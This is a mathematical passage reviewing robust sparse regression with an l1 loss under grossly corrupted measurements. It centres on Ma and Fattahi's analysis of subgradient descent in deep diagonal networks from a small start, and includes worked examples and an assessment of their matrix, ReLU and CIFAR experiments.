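Karmalkar and Price minimise $\|y - X\theta\|_1$ subject to $\|\theta\|_1 \le \lambda$. If $\lambda$ equals the $\ell_1$ norm of the true solution, the constraint allows a change $u$ from that solution only if the absolute values of its entries off the support sum to no more than those on the support. Allowed changes are therefore close to sparse, and order $k\log(d/k)$ measurements are enough to control them all. In the three-measurement example, the sums for $u = (-1, 2, 2)$ are 4 off the support and 1 on it, so the constraint excludes it.

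A drawback of the method is that $\lambda$ must be chosen. The true solution is not a candidate if $\lambda$ is too small, and if $\lambda$ is too large, the bound on the recovery error grows in proportion to the excess divided by $\sqrt{k}$. The method tolerates small errors in all the measurements as well as the gross ones.

A penalty can replace the limit. Su (2016), in *Compressed sensing with corrupted observations*, treats the coefficients and the errors as two unknown vectors and minimises $\|\theta\|_1 + \lambda\|e\|_1$ subject to $X\theta + e = y$. Substituting $e = y - X\theta$ gives the $\ell_1$ loss plus an $\ell_1$ penalty on the coefficients. Su's result allows the corrupted fraction to be arbitrarily close to 1. But the stated number of measurements, of order $k\log k$, cannot be enough when $k$ is much smaller than $d$, because $\ell_1$ minimisation needs order $k\log(d/k)$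 measurements even for exact data.

### Penalties on the layers

In a layered model, ordinary weight decay acts as a sparsity penalty. Suppose the weights of one coordinate are $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and their product is $\theta$. An arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{n=1}^N w_n^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N\lambda}{2}\,|\theta|^{2/N},$$

with equality when all the weights have the same size. Training therefore pays $\tfrac{N\lambda}{2}|\theta|^{2/N}$ for each coefficient.

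Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate*, describe earlier results showing that every local or global minimum of the layered problem gives a corresponding minimum of the penalised problem in the coefficients. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) proves a similar equivalence when the penalty acts on whole groups of weights and each group is multiplied by several trainable gates.

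With two layers the penalty is $\lambda\|\theta\|_1$, which is convex. The layered problem then has no false minima, and its minima are balanced. In the three-measurement example, the balanced solution is therefore a global minimum for every $\lambda$ between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac53$. *Performance analysis of tail-minimization and the linear rate of convergence* (2025) shows that, for a squared loss with a penalty on only some of the coefficients, every local minimum of the two-layer form is global and every saddle has a direction of negative curvature.

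With three or more layers, the power in the penalty is below 1, which creates false minima. For three layers, the penalty $|\theta|^{2/3}$ rises infinitely steeply from zero, while the loss can fall only in proportion to $|\theta|$. Moving a coefficient slightly away from zero therefore increases the penalised loss, whatever the data. For any set of coordinates, minimising the penalised loss over vectors that are zero outside the set gives a local minimum of the full problem. If the set is empty, this minimum is the origin, as in the scalar example with three layers.

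In the same example with three layers, the true solution $\theta^\star = (1,0,0)$ is a local minimum of the penalised loss for every positive $\lambda$ below $\tfrac53$, but it is the global minimum only for $\lambda$ between about 0.31 and 1.11. Below that range, vectors that fit the corrupted reading better have a lower penalised loss. Above it, the origin has the lowest. The penalty lets an algorithm settle at the true solution, but also at many wrong vectors.

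Xu and colleagues point to another problem, the flat region around zero. In their example, $x = y^K$ for an odd $K$, the loss is $(x - 1)^2$ and $y$ starts at $-1$. Plain gradient descent with a step size below $\tfrac14$ never crosses zero, because the gradient contains the factor $y^{K-1}$, which vanishes there. If the update leaves out this factor, $y$ converges to 1.

Their algorithm for general problems divides out most of this factor in each coordinate and keeps the weight decay. This also changes the penalty that the algorithm effectively minimises to a sum of two powers of the coefficients. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the resulting image classifiers were much sparser than those trained with an $\ell_1$ penalty and equally accurate.

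### A condition on the path

Ma and Fattahi keep the unpenalised loss but no longer require the true solution to be a minimum. They require only that the subgradients point in approximately the right direction at the vectors the algorithm visits. If the weights start near zero and the coefficients off the support stay small, the error $\theta^\star - w_1 \odot \cdots \odot w_N$ remains close to a sparse vector. The number of measurements needed then depends on $d$ only through a logarithm, although it grows faster with $k$ than restricted isometry requires. When data are scarce, the guarantee covers only runs that start near zero, and only for a limited number of iterations.

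## How the subgradient method reaches the true solution from a small start

When there are fewer measurements than coefficients and some measurements are wrong, every true solution has points arbitrarily close to it where the loss is lower. Ma and Fattahi nevertheless proved that the subgradient method comes close to a true solution if the network has at least two layers and all its weights start near zero. Small coefficients change slowly in a layered model, so those that should be zero stay small while the others grow to their true values.

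### The algorithm

Every weight starts at about $\alpha^{1/N}$ for some small $\alpha > 0$, so every coefficient starts at about $\alpha$. Each step multiplies the layers to get the current coefficients $\theta$, computes

$$q = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \operatorname{sign}\bigl(y_i - \langle \theta, x_i \rangle\bigr)\, x_i ,$$

and changes each layer by

$$w_n \;\leftarrow\; w_n + \eta\; q \odot \prod_{l \ne n} w_l ,$$

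where $\eta$ is the step size. The vector $q$ is minus a subgradient of the loss in the coefficients, and we call its entry $q_j$ the push on coefficient $j$. (The formula in Ma and Fattahi's description of the algorithm has the opposite sign and would raise the loss. Their proofs use the version above.) Only the signs of the prediction errors enter, not their sizes. The algorithm contains no sparsity penalty and does not need to know $k$, $p$ or which measurements are corrupted.

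If the layers are equal and positive, a small step changes coefficient $j$ by about

$$N \eta\, q_j\, \theta_j^{\,2 - 2/N} .$$

With one layer, each step changes the coefficient $\theta_j$ by $\eta q_j$, whatever the size of $\theta_j$. With two layers, the change is $2\eta q_j \theta_j$, so a coefficient of one millionth moves a million times more slowly than a coefficient of 1 for the same $q_j$.

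### Where the push points

Let $z = \theta^\star - \theta$ be the current error. Measurement $i$ then has the prediction error $\langle x_i, z\rangle + \varepsilon_i$. Fix $\varepsilon_i$, average over the Gaussian input $x_i$, and split $x_i$ into a part along $z$ and a part perpendicular to it. The sign of the prediction error depends only on the part along $z$. The perpendicular part is independent of that sign, so it averages to zero. The part along $z$ averages to

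$$\sqrt{2/\pi}\; e^{-\varepsilon_i^2 / (2\|z\|^2)} .$$

A clean measurement therefore pushes towards the truth with an average strength of about 0.80. A measurement whose error is several times larger than $\|z\|$ contributes almost nothing on average, but its average push never points the wrong way. Over all measurements the average push is

$$\varphi(z)\, \frac{z}{\|z\|}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\Bigl(1 - p + p\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2\|z\|^2)}\bigr]\Bigr).$$

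With 10% corruption, $\varphi$ lies between 0.72 and 0.80. It is positive for every corruption rate $p$ below 1, so the average push is in the right direction even if most of the measurements are wrong. This depends on the errors being independent of the inputs. An opponent who sees the inputs could choose errors whose pushes add up in the wrong direction.

The algorithm uses the push from one finite data set, not the average. Proposition 1 in Ma and Fattahi bounds the difference. With high probability,

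$$\Bigl| q_j - \varphi(z)\,\frac{z_j}{\|z\|} \Bigr| \le \delta \quad \text{for every coefficient } j$$

holds at the same time for all errors $z$ that are nearly $k$-sparse, provided that

$$m \;\ge\; C\,\Lambda\,\frac{k}{(1-p)^2\,\delta^2}$$

for some constant $C$, where $\Lambda$ is the product of $\log d$, $\log(R/\vartheta)$ and the square of $\log m$. "Nearly $k$-sparse" means within distance $\vartheta$ of a $k$-sparse vector, and $R$ is the largest length of $z$ that the bound covers. The length of $z$ must also be at least of order $\sqrt{dm/k}\;\vartheta \log(1/\vartheta)$, so the dense part of the error has to be much smaller than the error itself. For $d = 500$, $m = 300$ and $k = 5$, the factor $\sqrt{dm/k}$ is about 173.

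The proposition is the vector form of a property that *Sign-RIP* (Ma and Fattahi, 2021) introduced for low-rank matrices. Ordinary restricted isometry concerns the lengths of measured matrices, and it fails when the measurements contain gross errors. The property, also called Sign-RIP, instead requires the subgradients of the $\ell_1$ loss to be close to their ideal values. It needs almost the same number of measurements as ordinary restricted isometry.

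The bound applies to each entry of $q$, and no comparable bound holds for its total length. Suppose $z$ is exactly sparse. The inputs at an off-support coordinate $j$ are independent of all the signs, so $q_j$ is an average of $m$ independent standard Gaussian variables and has standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$. This is only 0.058 in the example with $d = 500$, $m = 300$ and $k = 5$. But the 495 off-support entries have a combined length of about 1.28, while the part of the push that points to the truth has length at most 0.80, so most of $q$ is noise spread thinly over many coordinates.

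### Growth on and off the support

In a two-layer model, each step multiplies a coefficient by about $1 + 2\eta q_j$. While all coefficients are small, $z$ is close to $\theta^\star$, so the push on a coefficient in the support is about $\varphi\,\theta^\star_j/\|\theta^\star\|$, give or take $\delta$. The coefficient grows by a nearly constant factor per step and reaches its true size after about

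$$\frac{\|\theta^\star\|}{2\varphi\,\eta\,\theta^\star_j}\,\log\frac1\alpha$$

steps. As it gets there, $z_j$ shrinks and the growth stops. The largest coefficients arrive first. The error then becomes shorter, and the push on the remaining coefficients gets stronger, because the average push always has length $\varphi$.

Because of this fixed length, a constant step size limits the final accuracy. Near the true solution, a step still changes a coefficient by up to about $2\eta\theta^\star_j$, so the coefficients oscillate around their true values with errors of order $\eta$.

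At an off-support coordinate, $z_j$ equals $-\theta_j$, and the average push pulls the coefficient back towards zero. Only the deviation can make it grow, so it grows by a factor of at most about $1 + 2\eta\delta$ per step. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero entry of $\theta^\star$. By the time the smallest true coefficient has arrived, an off-support coefficient has grown from $\alpha$ to at most about

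$$\alpha^{\,1 - \sqrt k\,\kappa\,\delta/\varphi} .$$

If $\delta$ is well below $\varphi/(\sqrt k\,\kappa)$, a smaller start makes this as small as we like. With $\delta$ at that scale, Proposition 1 gives on the order of $k^2\kappa^2$ measurements, up to logarithms. One factor of $k$ comes from controlling all sparse errors at once. The other arises because a push of fixed length is spread across $k$ equal coefficients, so each gets only $1/\sqrt k$ of it.

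Suppose the true vector in the 500-coefficient example has five equal non-zero entries and the corrupted readings are far off. Each true coefficient then gets a push of about 0.32, while the largest push on the 495 off-support coefficients is typically about 0.19. If $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ and the pushes stay roughly constant during the growth phase, the largest off-support coefficient is about 0.003 when the true coefficients reach their correct values. It has grown about 3,000-fold but is still small.

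### Why the layers stay nearly equal

Let $u$ and $v$ be the two weights at one coordinate. One step turns them into $u + \eta q v$ and $v + \eta q u$. Adding and subtracting gives

$$u + v \;\to\; (1 + \eta q)(u + v), \qquad u - v \;\to\; (1 - \eta q)(u - v).$$

On the support, the push is positive during the growth phase, so the sum of the layers grows and their difference shrinks. Off the support, both weights are still close to $\sqrt\alpha$, so their difference is small. The method therefore approaches the balanced solution, around which the loss is flat. It stays far from true solutions such as the one with a layer of all ones, from which the loss falls steeply.

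With any number of layers, a step changes each layer's squared weight at coordinate $j$ by the same amount, $2\eta q_j\theta_j$, up to terms of order $\eta^2$. The differences between these squared weights therefore stay close to their tiny starting values.

### Why one layer fails

With one layer, the deviation acts on the coefficient directly, so an off-support coefficient drifts by up to $\eta\delta$ per step however small it is. For $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\tfrac1\eta\log\tfrac1\alpha \approx 13.8/\eta$ steps, a constant deviation of 0.05 moves a one-layer coefficient by $13.8 \times 0.05 \approx 0.7$. In a two-layer model, the same deviation doubles each weight from 0.001 to 0.002, and the coefficient rises from $10^{-6}$ to about $4 \times 10^{-6}$.

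The figure of 0.7 leaves out the pull back towards zero, which grows with the coefficient. For a single coordinate, the pull cancels the drift once the coefficient reaches $\delta/\varphi$ times the length of the error, or about 7% of it. When data are scarce, the pull cannot cancel the drift in all coordinates at once. With 300 measurements, typical deviations of 0.058 would be cancelled at coefficients of about 8% of the error's length. But 495 coefficients of that size would have a combined length 1.8 times that of the whole error, which is impossible because the error includes them. The off-support coefficients therefore keep growing until the error is no longer sparse and Proposition 1 stops applying.

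### The three-measurement example, step by step

The example with $\theta^\star = (1, 0, 0)$, inputs $(2,1,0)$, $(2,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and readings 2, 2 and 6 is small enough to follow by hand. Let the steps be very small, and measure time as the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$. At the start all three predictions are too low, so the push is a third of the sum of the inputs:

$$q = \bigl(\tfrac53, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\bigr).$$

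With one layer starting at zero, the coefficients move along this direction until they fit the first two measurements, at $(\tfrac56, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. They then move in the direction $(-1, 2, 2)$ until they also fit the corrupted measurement. Throughout the run, they never get closer than 0.49 to the true solution.

With two layers and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the first coefficient grows as $\alpha e^{10t/3}$ and the others as $\alpha e^{4t/3}$. When the first reaches 1, the others are at $\alpha^{0.6}$, or about 0.00025.

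With three layers, each weight starts at 0.01. A step changes a weight $w$ by $\eta q_j w^2$, so $1/w$ falls at the constant rate $q_j$. For the first coefficient, $1/w$ falls from 100 to 1. For the others, it falls only to about 60, so those coefficients rise only from $10^{-6}$ to $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

The first two measurements now fit. Their errors keep changing sign, and on average this leaves no push on the first coefficient. The prediction for the corrupted measurement is still below its measured value, which leaves a push of $\tfrac14$ on the other two coefficients. They begin to grow from very small values.

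| Layers | Time until the first two measurements fit | Coefficients 2 and 3 at that point | Further time until they exceed 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | already above |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.00025 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 0.0000045 | 223 |

The three-layer run takes 14 times as long as the two-layer run to get close to the true solution, but stays close for 30 times as long. Both runs eventually move away and, because equal layers cannot produce a negative coefficient, end at $(0, 2, 2)$, where the loss is $\tfrac23$, compared with $\tfrac53$ at the true solution.

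The starting size matters. If the coefficients of the two-layer model start at 0.1 instead of one millionth, the wrong ones have already reached 0.24 by the time the first two measurements fit.

### The guarantees for two layers and for more

Theorem 2 in Ma and Fattahi covers two layers that both start at order $\sqrt\alpha$, with a constant step size. It requires

$$m \;\ge\; C\,\Lambda'\,\frac{k^2\kappa^2}{(1-p)^2},$$

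where the logarithmic factor $\Lambda'$ differs from $\Lambda$ only in having $\log(\|\theta^\star\|/\alpha)$ in place of $\log(R/\vartheta)$.

After some number of steps $\bar T$, between order $\tfrac1\eta\log\tfrac1\alpha$ and $k^{3/2}$ times that, the error in the coefficients is at most of the order of the larger of

$$\eta\,\theta^\star_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad d\sqrt m\;\alpha^{\,1 - \rho}, \qquad \rho \approx \frac{k^2}{(1-p)\sqrt m} \text{ up to logarithms.}$$

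The first term comes from the jumping caused by the step size, and the second comes from off-support growth. The factor $d\sqrt m$ comes from the condition in Proposition 1 that the error be much longer than its dense part.

The second term is small only if $\rho$ is below 1, which requires $m$ to exceed order $k^4$, whereas the theorem's condition has only $k^2$. This gap arises because the full proof treats the true coefficients as arriving one after another and adds up their times, although all of them grow from the start. The shorter sketch in the main text counts them together, which gives an exponent consistent with $k^2\kappa^2$ measurements.

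For a target error $\epsilon$, Ma and Fattahi choose $\eta$ of order $\epsilon$ and $\alpha = \epsilon^2/(d^2 m)$. The method then needs about $\tfrac1\epsilon \log\tfrac d\epsilon$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $d = 500$ and $m = 300$, $\alpha$ is about $10^{-12}$, so each weight starts at about one millionth.

Theorem 3 covers three or more layers, and its required number of measurements contains $\kappa^4$ instead of $\kappa^2$. The error is at most of order $N\eta\,\theta^\star_{\max}$ or $d\sqrt m\,\alpha$, whichever is larger. The exponent of $\alpha$ is now 1 because the off-support coefficients grow only by a constant factor while the coefficients on the support reach their true values, as in the three-layer example. In the case with five equal coefficients and a largest deviation of 0.19, the worst off-support coefficient grows from $10^{-6}$ to about $10^{-5}$ with three layers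 and to 0.003 with two.

Deeper models can also start with larger weights. For the same target of 0.01, $\alpha = \epsilon/(d\sqrt m)$ is about $10^{-6}$, so each layer of a three-layer model starts at about 0.01.

A small start makes the method take more steps, of order $\tfrac{1}{N\eta}\,\alpha^{-(N-2)/N}$. Ma and Fattahi give the number as $(1/\epsilon)^{1 + (N-2)/N}$, which approaches $1/\epsilon^2$ for very deep models. Their formula omits a factor of $(d\sqrt m)^{(N-2)/N}$ that comes from their choice of $\alpha$. With the constants set to 1, for three layers and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 460 steps and the omitted factor is about 20, so the method needs on the order of 9,500 steps, compared with 2,700 for two layers.

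Both theorems also bound how long the method stays near the truth. For a period of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-p)^2}{k}}$$

times $\bar T$, the error remains small. This factor is about 7 for $m = 300$, $p = 10\%$ and $k = 5$. It is roughly $1/\delta$, because the off-support coefficients grow at a rate proportional to $\delta$ while the true ones grow at a rate that does not depend on it. The proof measures the period against the shortest arrival time that the theorem allows. If the method arrives late, the factor is smaller. For two layers, the bound on the error also weakens during this period, from about $d\sqrt m\,\alpha$ to about $d\sqrt m\,\sqrt\alpha$, while for three or more layers it stays the same.

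If $m$ exceeds order $d\log(m)/(1-p)^2$, Proposition 1 holds for every error, sparse or dense. In a two-layer model, the off-support coefficients then shrink once the method reaches the true solution, each step multiplying them by about $1 - \eta/\sqrt d$, and the method stays there. With more layers, they shrink more slowly, and the theorem requires order $d^{\,2-2/N}$ measurements. For three layers and $d = 500$, that is about 4,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

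The theorems are asymptotic, and the logarithms in their conditions greatly increase the number of measurements required. With all constants set to 1, $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 10$ equal coefficients, $\|\theta^\star\| = 1$, $p = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the condition in Theorem 2 requires about 3.6 million measurements, far more than the number of coefficients.

### The experiment with 500 coefficients

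Ma and Fattahi ran the method on the example with 500 coefficients, 300 measurements and 10% corruption, a case the theorems do not cover. The one-layer model quickly fitted the errors, and its coefficients ended up far from the truth. The two-layer model came close to the truth and stayed there for much longer than it took to get there. The three-layer model took longer but came closer. These results with so few measurements suggest that the large logarithms come from the proof and are not needed for the method to work.

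Additional runs in the supplement used four, five and six layers, with a step size of 0.001, later cut to 0.0001 and 0.00001. These models were about equally accurate, and more accurate than those with one or two layers. The error therefore does not keep falling as layers are added, at least at the accuracy these runs could reach.

With constant steps, training could take millions of iterations even on this small problem. Further experiments therefore used geometric step sizes, which shrink by a constant factor at each step, on models with two and three layers and with $\alpha$ equal to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. This cut the number of iterations by a factor of up to 1,000, with final errors on the order of $10^{-6}$. The error seemed to fall by a constant factor per step, but there is no proof of this.

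Geometrically shrinking steps remove the jumps around the true solution, which are proportional in size to $\eta$. They also limit off-support growth, because their sum is finite. In a two-layer model, a coefficient with a deviation of at most $\delta$ grows by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta\sum\eta_t}$, even if training never stops. The shrinking steps therefore act as a form of early stopping, but their sum must be large enough for the true coefficients to reach their values.

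### Squared loss and the bias of a small start

The subgradient method reaches a sparse solution even though the loss has no term that favors sparsity. This is an implicit bias, meaning a preference that comes from the algorithm rather than the loss. Researchers have studied implicit bias most thoroughly for squared error with exact or slightly noisy data.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their two-layer model writes each coefficient as $\beta_j = w_{+,j}^2 - w_{-,j}^2$, which can take either sign and starts at zero because all weights start at $\alpha$. Gradient flow preserves the difference of squares $u^2 - v^2$ of two separate weights $u$ and $v$ for any differentiable loss, so weights that start with equal magnitudes keep equal magnitudes,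 and a shared weight $w$ can replace them here.

Gradient flow multiplies each weight at a rate given by the gradient. If $s$ is the accumulated push over the whole run, up to a constant factor, then

$$\beta_j = \alpha^2\,(e^{s_j} - e^{-s_j}) = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(s_j).$$

Every gradient of the loss in the coefficients is a combination of the inputs, so $s$ is one as well. A vector that fits the data and has this form is exactly the one that minimises

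$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_j q\!\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(t) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + t^2} + t \operatorname{arcsinh}\frac t2 ,$$

among all vectors that fit. (Here $q$ is a function of one number, not the push.) For large $\alpha$, $Q_\alpha$ behaves like the sum of squared coefficients. For small $\alpha$, it behaves like the $\ell_1$ norm.

The earlier example with exact measurements shows the transition. The inputs are $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,0,1)$, both readings are 2, and every vector of the form $(1-s, 2s, 2s)$ fits both readings. The equations are easy to solve because $s_1$ has to be four times $s_2$.

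| $\alpha^2$ | Coefficients 2 and 3 at the end |
|---|---|
| very large | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.217 |
| 0.01 | 0.028 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.00003 |

The top row is the shortest vector that fits. For small $\alpha$, the last column is close to $(\alpha^2)^{3/4}$. The exponent is $1 - \tfrac14$, where $\tfrac14$ is the off-support entry of the combination $(1, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ that certified the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. If that entry were 0.99, the exponent would be only 0.01, and the start would have to be extremely small. For this reason, Woodworth and colleagues warn that the start may have to be exponentially small to get close to the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, although a moderately large start is enough to get close to the shortest one. For $d = 500$, an $\ell_1$ norm of 5 and a tolerance of 10%, their sufficient condition is $\alpha \le e^{-1000}$.

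Depth weakens this requirement. In a three-layer model with positive weights, the wrong coefficients in the example end at about 2.4 times their starting value, so they shrink in proportion to that value. Woodworth and colleagues found that depth speeds up the transition to the $\ell_1$ regime, and *Closed-form $\ell_r$ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (2025) includes this effect in its formulas for the size of the learned coefficients. With one layer there is no such regime, and *Compressive Sensing* (2026) points out that gradient flow then favours the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. Zhao and colleagues proved that, in the limit of an infinitely small start, deep diagonal networks and general two-layer networks converge to the minimiser of a modified $\ell_1$ norm.

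#### Wrong readings under squared error

A bias towards a small $\ell_1$ norm does not protect against corrupted measurements, because gradient flow on squared error still ends at a vector that fits all the readings. It also goes astray earlier. Under squared error, each measurement pushes in proportion to its prediction error. In the three-measurement example with a third reading of 6, the initial push is proportional to

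$$2\,(2,1,0) + 2\,(2,0,1) + 6\,(1,1,1) = (14, 8, 8).$$

If the third reading were 1,001, the push would be $(1009, 1003, 1003)$, and the wrong coefficients would grow almost as fast as the right one. Under absolute error, the push is proportional to $(5, 2, 2)$ in both cases.

#### Stopping early

When every measurement has small noise, stopping early is enough. Vaskevicius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2019), in *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery*, showed that gradient descent with early stopping on a layered model reaches the minimax error rate, the best worst-case rate any method can guarantee.

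Later work relates stopping time to penalty strength. The lasso is regression with squared error and an $\ell_1$ penalty, and its regularisation path is the family of solutions for all penalty strengths. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (2025) links the lasso path to the average of the training path. Earlier comparisons found clear differences because they used the training path itself. A finite stopping time corresponds to a non-zero penalty. In the experiments of *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026), networks stopped early were close to the solutions of a regression with $Q_\alpha$ as an explicit penalty, and later stopping matched a weaker penalty.

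### Where the guarantee stops

#### The sign of the coefficients

Ma and Fattahi assume that $\theta^\star$ has no negative entries. For two layers, the formulas for $u + v$ and $u - v$ show what happens without this assumption. A negative push shrinks the sum and increases the difference, so the product can become negative, but only if the layers differ at the start. Starting one layer at zero and the other at a small positive value allows both signs, because the sum and the difference are then equally large. The model with $w_+^2 - w_-^2$ also allows both signs, by adding a second set of weights.

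#### The size of the start

The guarantee requires every weight to start small, including those at coordinates that should end at zero. Weights from an earlier training run may be too large. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) reports that training does not drive false coefficients inherited from pretraining to zero, while a weighted lasso keeps penalising them.

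The small start determines which of the many possible end points the subgradient method approaches here. Convergence itself does not depend on a small start. In plots by Cai and colleagues, the method with steps of order $1/k$ at iteration $k$ often converges from random starts on related problems with corrupted data.

#### Gaussian inputs

The calculation behind Proposition 1 assumes that the entries of $x_i$ are independent. If they are correlated with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average push of a clean measurement points along $\Sigma z$ instead of $z$. Suppose two true coefficients are equal and a third is zero. The inputs of the first two are uncorrelated with each other, but each has a correlation of 0.6 with the input of the third. At the start the average pushes are in the ratio $1 : 1 : 1.2$, so the third coefficient grows fastest. More data would not change this, because it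 reduces only the deviation from these averages.

#### Eventual overfitting

When $m \le d$ and some readings are wrong, no true solution is stable, so a run with constant steps must eventually be stopped, though depth makes the stopping time less critical. Ma and Fattahi present flatness in their abstract as a way to avoid early stopping, but in discussing the two-layer theorem they say that the method may slowly move to an overfitted solution after staying near the truth for a long time.

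Measurements kept out of training can show when to stop, even if some of them are corrupted. Let $z$ be the difference between the estimate and the truth. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the average of $|\langle x, z\rangle + \varepsilon|$ over Gaussian inputs $x$ increases with the length of $z$, so the expected absolute error on new measurements is lowest at the truth. The 2026 paper on fine-tuning proposes a rule that needs no extra data: stop when the gradient at the next coordinate about to become non-zero is below a threshold. With high probability, the gradient exceeds this threshold at the remaining true coordinates but not at false ones. The paper's proof does not cover the $\ell_1$ loss with gross errors.

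## Experiments with deep matrix products and nonlinear networks

Ma and Fattahi prove theorems only about diagonal networks, but they also trained products of full matrices, small networks with a nonlinearity, and image classifiers, all with the $\ell_1$ loss on partly corrupted data.

### Deep matrix recovery

The ground truth in the matrix experiment is a random $20 \times 20$ matrix of rank 3. It has 400 entries, but $3 \times (20 + 20 - 3) = 111$ numbers are enough to specify a matrix of this rank. Of the 180 Gaussian measurements, 9 (5%) have a Gaussian error with standard deviation 10. The model is a product of two, three or four $20 \times 20$ matrices, so it can produce any $20 \times 20$ matrix and fit all 180 measurements, including the corrupted ones. The subgradient method starts from small random weights and uses a step size of 0.001.

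The four-layer product came closest to the true solution. Ma and Fattahi describe its error as proportional to the step size, but they used only one step size, so the runs can't show how the error changes with it. They also tested no products deeper than four layers. In the diagonal networks, going from four to six layers made little difference.

These runs do not test whether a true solution is stationary, but we can work it out for this set-up. Suppose one layer equals the true matrix and the others are the identity. Changing that layer can change the product by any matrix, and there are fewer measurements (180) than entries (400). The loss therefore falls at first order, as in a diagonal network with a layer of ones, so this true solution is not stationary.

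At a balanced solution, every layer has rank 3, so to first order the product can change only within a 111-dimensional space. The formula for the $\ell_1$ threshold in the comparison with restricted isometry gives about 1.26 measurements per dimension at 5% corruption, or about 139 measurements for this space. The experiment uses 180, so its balanced solutions are very probably stationary.

The true solutions are not minima because each layer can also use the 17 directions that the true matrix lacks. As in a diagonal network, small changes to the layers affect the product in those directions only at order $N$. Depth therefore slows overfitting here too, which fits the experiment.

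The argument about small initialization is harder to extend to matrix products. In a diagonal network, each coefficient grows in its own fixed coordinate, but in a matrix product the directions also change during training and have to align with the right ones.

### ReLU networks on a synthetic function

A ReLU network applies the function $\max\{0, z\}$ to every number that passes from one weight matrix to the next. Ma and Fattahi trained such networks with two, three and four layers on

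$$y_i = \sin(\langle \theta^\star, x_i \rangle) + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\theta^\star$ has 50 entries and only two of them are non-zero. A network that learns this function has to ignore 48 of its 50 inputs. There were 1,500 samples, and 5% of them, or 75, carried Gaussian errors with standard deviation 5. Those errors are typically several times larger than the clean values, which lie between $-1$ and 1.

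Even a perfectly trained ReLU network has some error in fitting a sine, because the network is piecewise linear. The four-layer network's error fell to this level despite the corrupted samples.

This is evidence that the subgradient method with the $\ell_1$ loss can resist gross errors in a nonlinear model. It is weaker evidence about depth. Unlike an extra linear layer, an extra ReLU layer enlarges the set of functions the network can represent, so a deeper network may just be better at approximating a sine. The experiment also doesn't test whether true solutions are stationary, because no setting of the weights reproduces the sine exactly.

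### Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

The last experiment uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Ma and Fattahi gave 10% of the training images random labels, then trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, image classifiers with 18, 34 and 50 layers, using either the $\ell_1$ loss or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

For the $\ell_1$ loss, the target is a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. When 10% of CIFAR-10 labels are replaced with random ones, about 91% of the labels are still right, because a random label is correct one time in ten. The $\ell_1$ loss is lowest at the median, so if the network can't distinguish the images with wrong labels, its best output is still 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs the label probabilities,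 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. Both outputs pick the right class, so this calculation alone doesn't explain a gap in accuracy. A gap can arise if one loss leads the network to memorise more of the wrong labels.

The median causes a problem when there are many classes. If no class has a probability above one half for some image, outputting 0 for every class minimizes the $\ell_1$ loss. On CIFAR-100, Ma and Fattahi therefore multiplied the error on the labelled class by 5 and raised its target from 1 to 2. With this scaling, the best output for a class switches from 0 to 2 once its probability exceeds one sixth.

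The table gives the best test accuracy of each run. The preprint and the NeurIPS version give different accuracies for the $\ell_1$ loss on CIFAR-100 but agree on the rest.

| Data and loss | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 91.52% | 91.53% | 90.87% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 94.16% | 93.13% | 92.68% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 70.17% | 71.22% | 71.30% |
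| CIFAR-100, $\ell_1$ (preprint) | 73.69% | 74.27% | 75.19% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_1$ (NeurIPS version) | 73.14% | 74.86% | 76.46% |

The $\ell_1$ loss gave higher accuracy in every comparison, by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.0 to 5.2 points on CIFAR-100. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, accuracy with the $\ell_1$ loss fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 but rose on CIFAR-100, by 1.5 points in the preprint and 3.3 in the NeurIPS version. Ma and Fattahi say the rise on CIFAR-100 agrees with their theory, but the theory doesn't explain the fall on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also differs between the two versions by up to 1.3 points for the same network and loss, which is large compared with most of the differences between depths.

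The experiment is also far from the setting of the theorems. The weights started at PyTorch's default values, not near zero. Each ResNet block adds its output to its input, so the network is not a plain product of layers that vanishes when the weights are small. The table reports the best accuracy of each run, as if every run had been stopped at the ideal moment. It can't show whether deeper models need early stopping less, which is one of the main benefits that Ma and Fattahi claim for depth.

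### Results for three or more full matrices

Several results from 2025 and 2026 cover products of three or more full matrices, but only for squared error and data without gross errors. Cai and colleagues treat the $\ell_1$ loss with gross errors, but their models have at most two factors. No convergence theorem therefore covers the $20 \times 20$ experiment.

#### Few measurements

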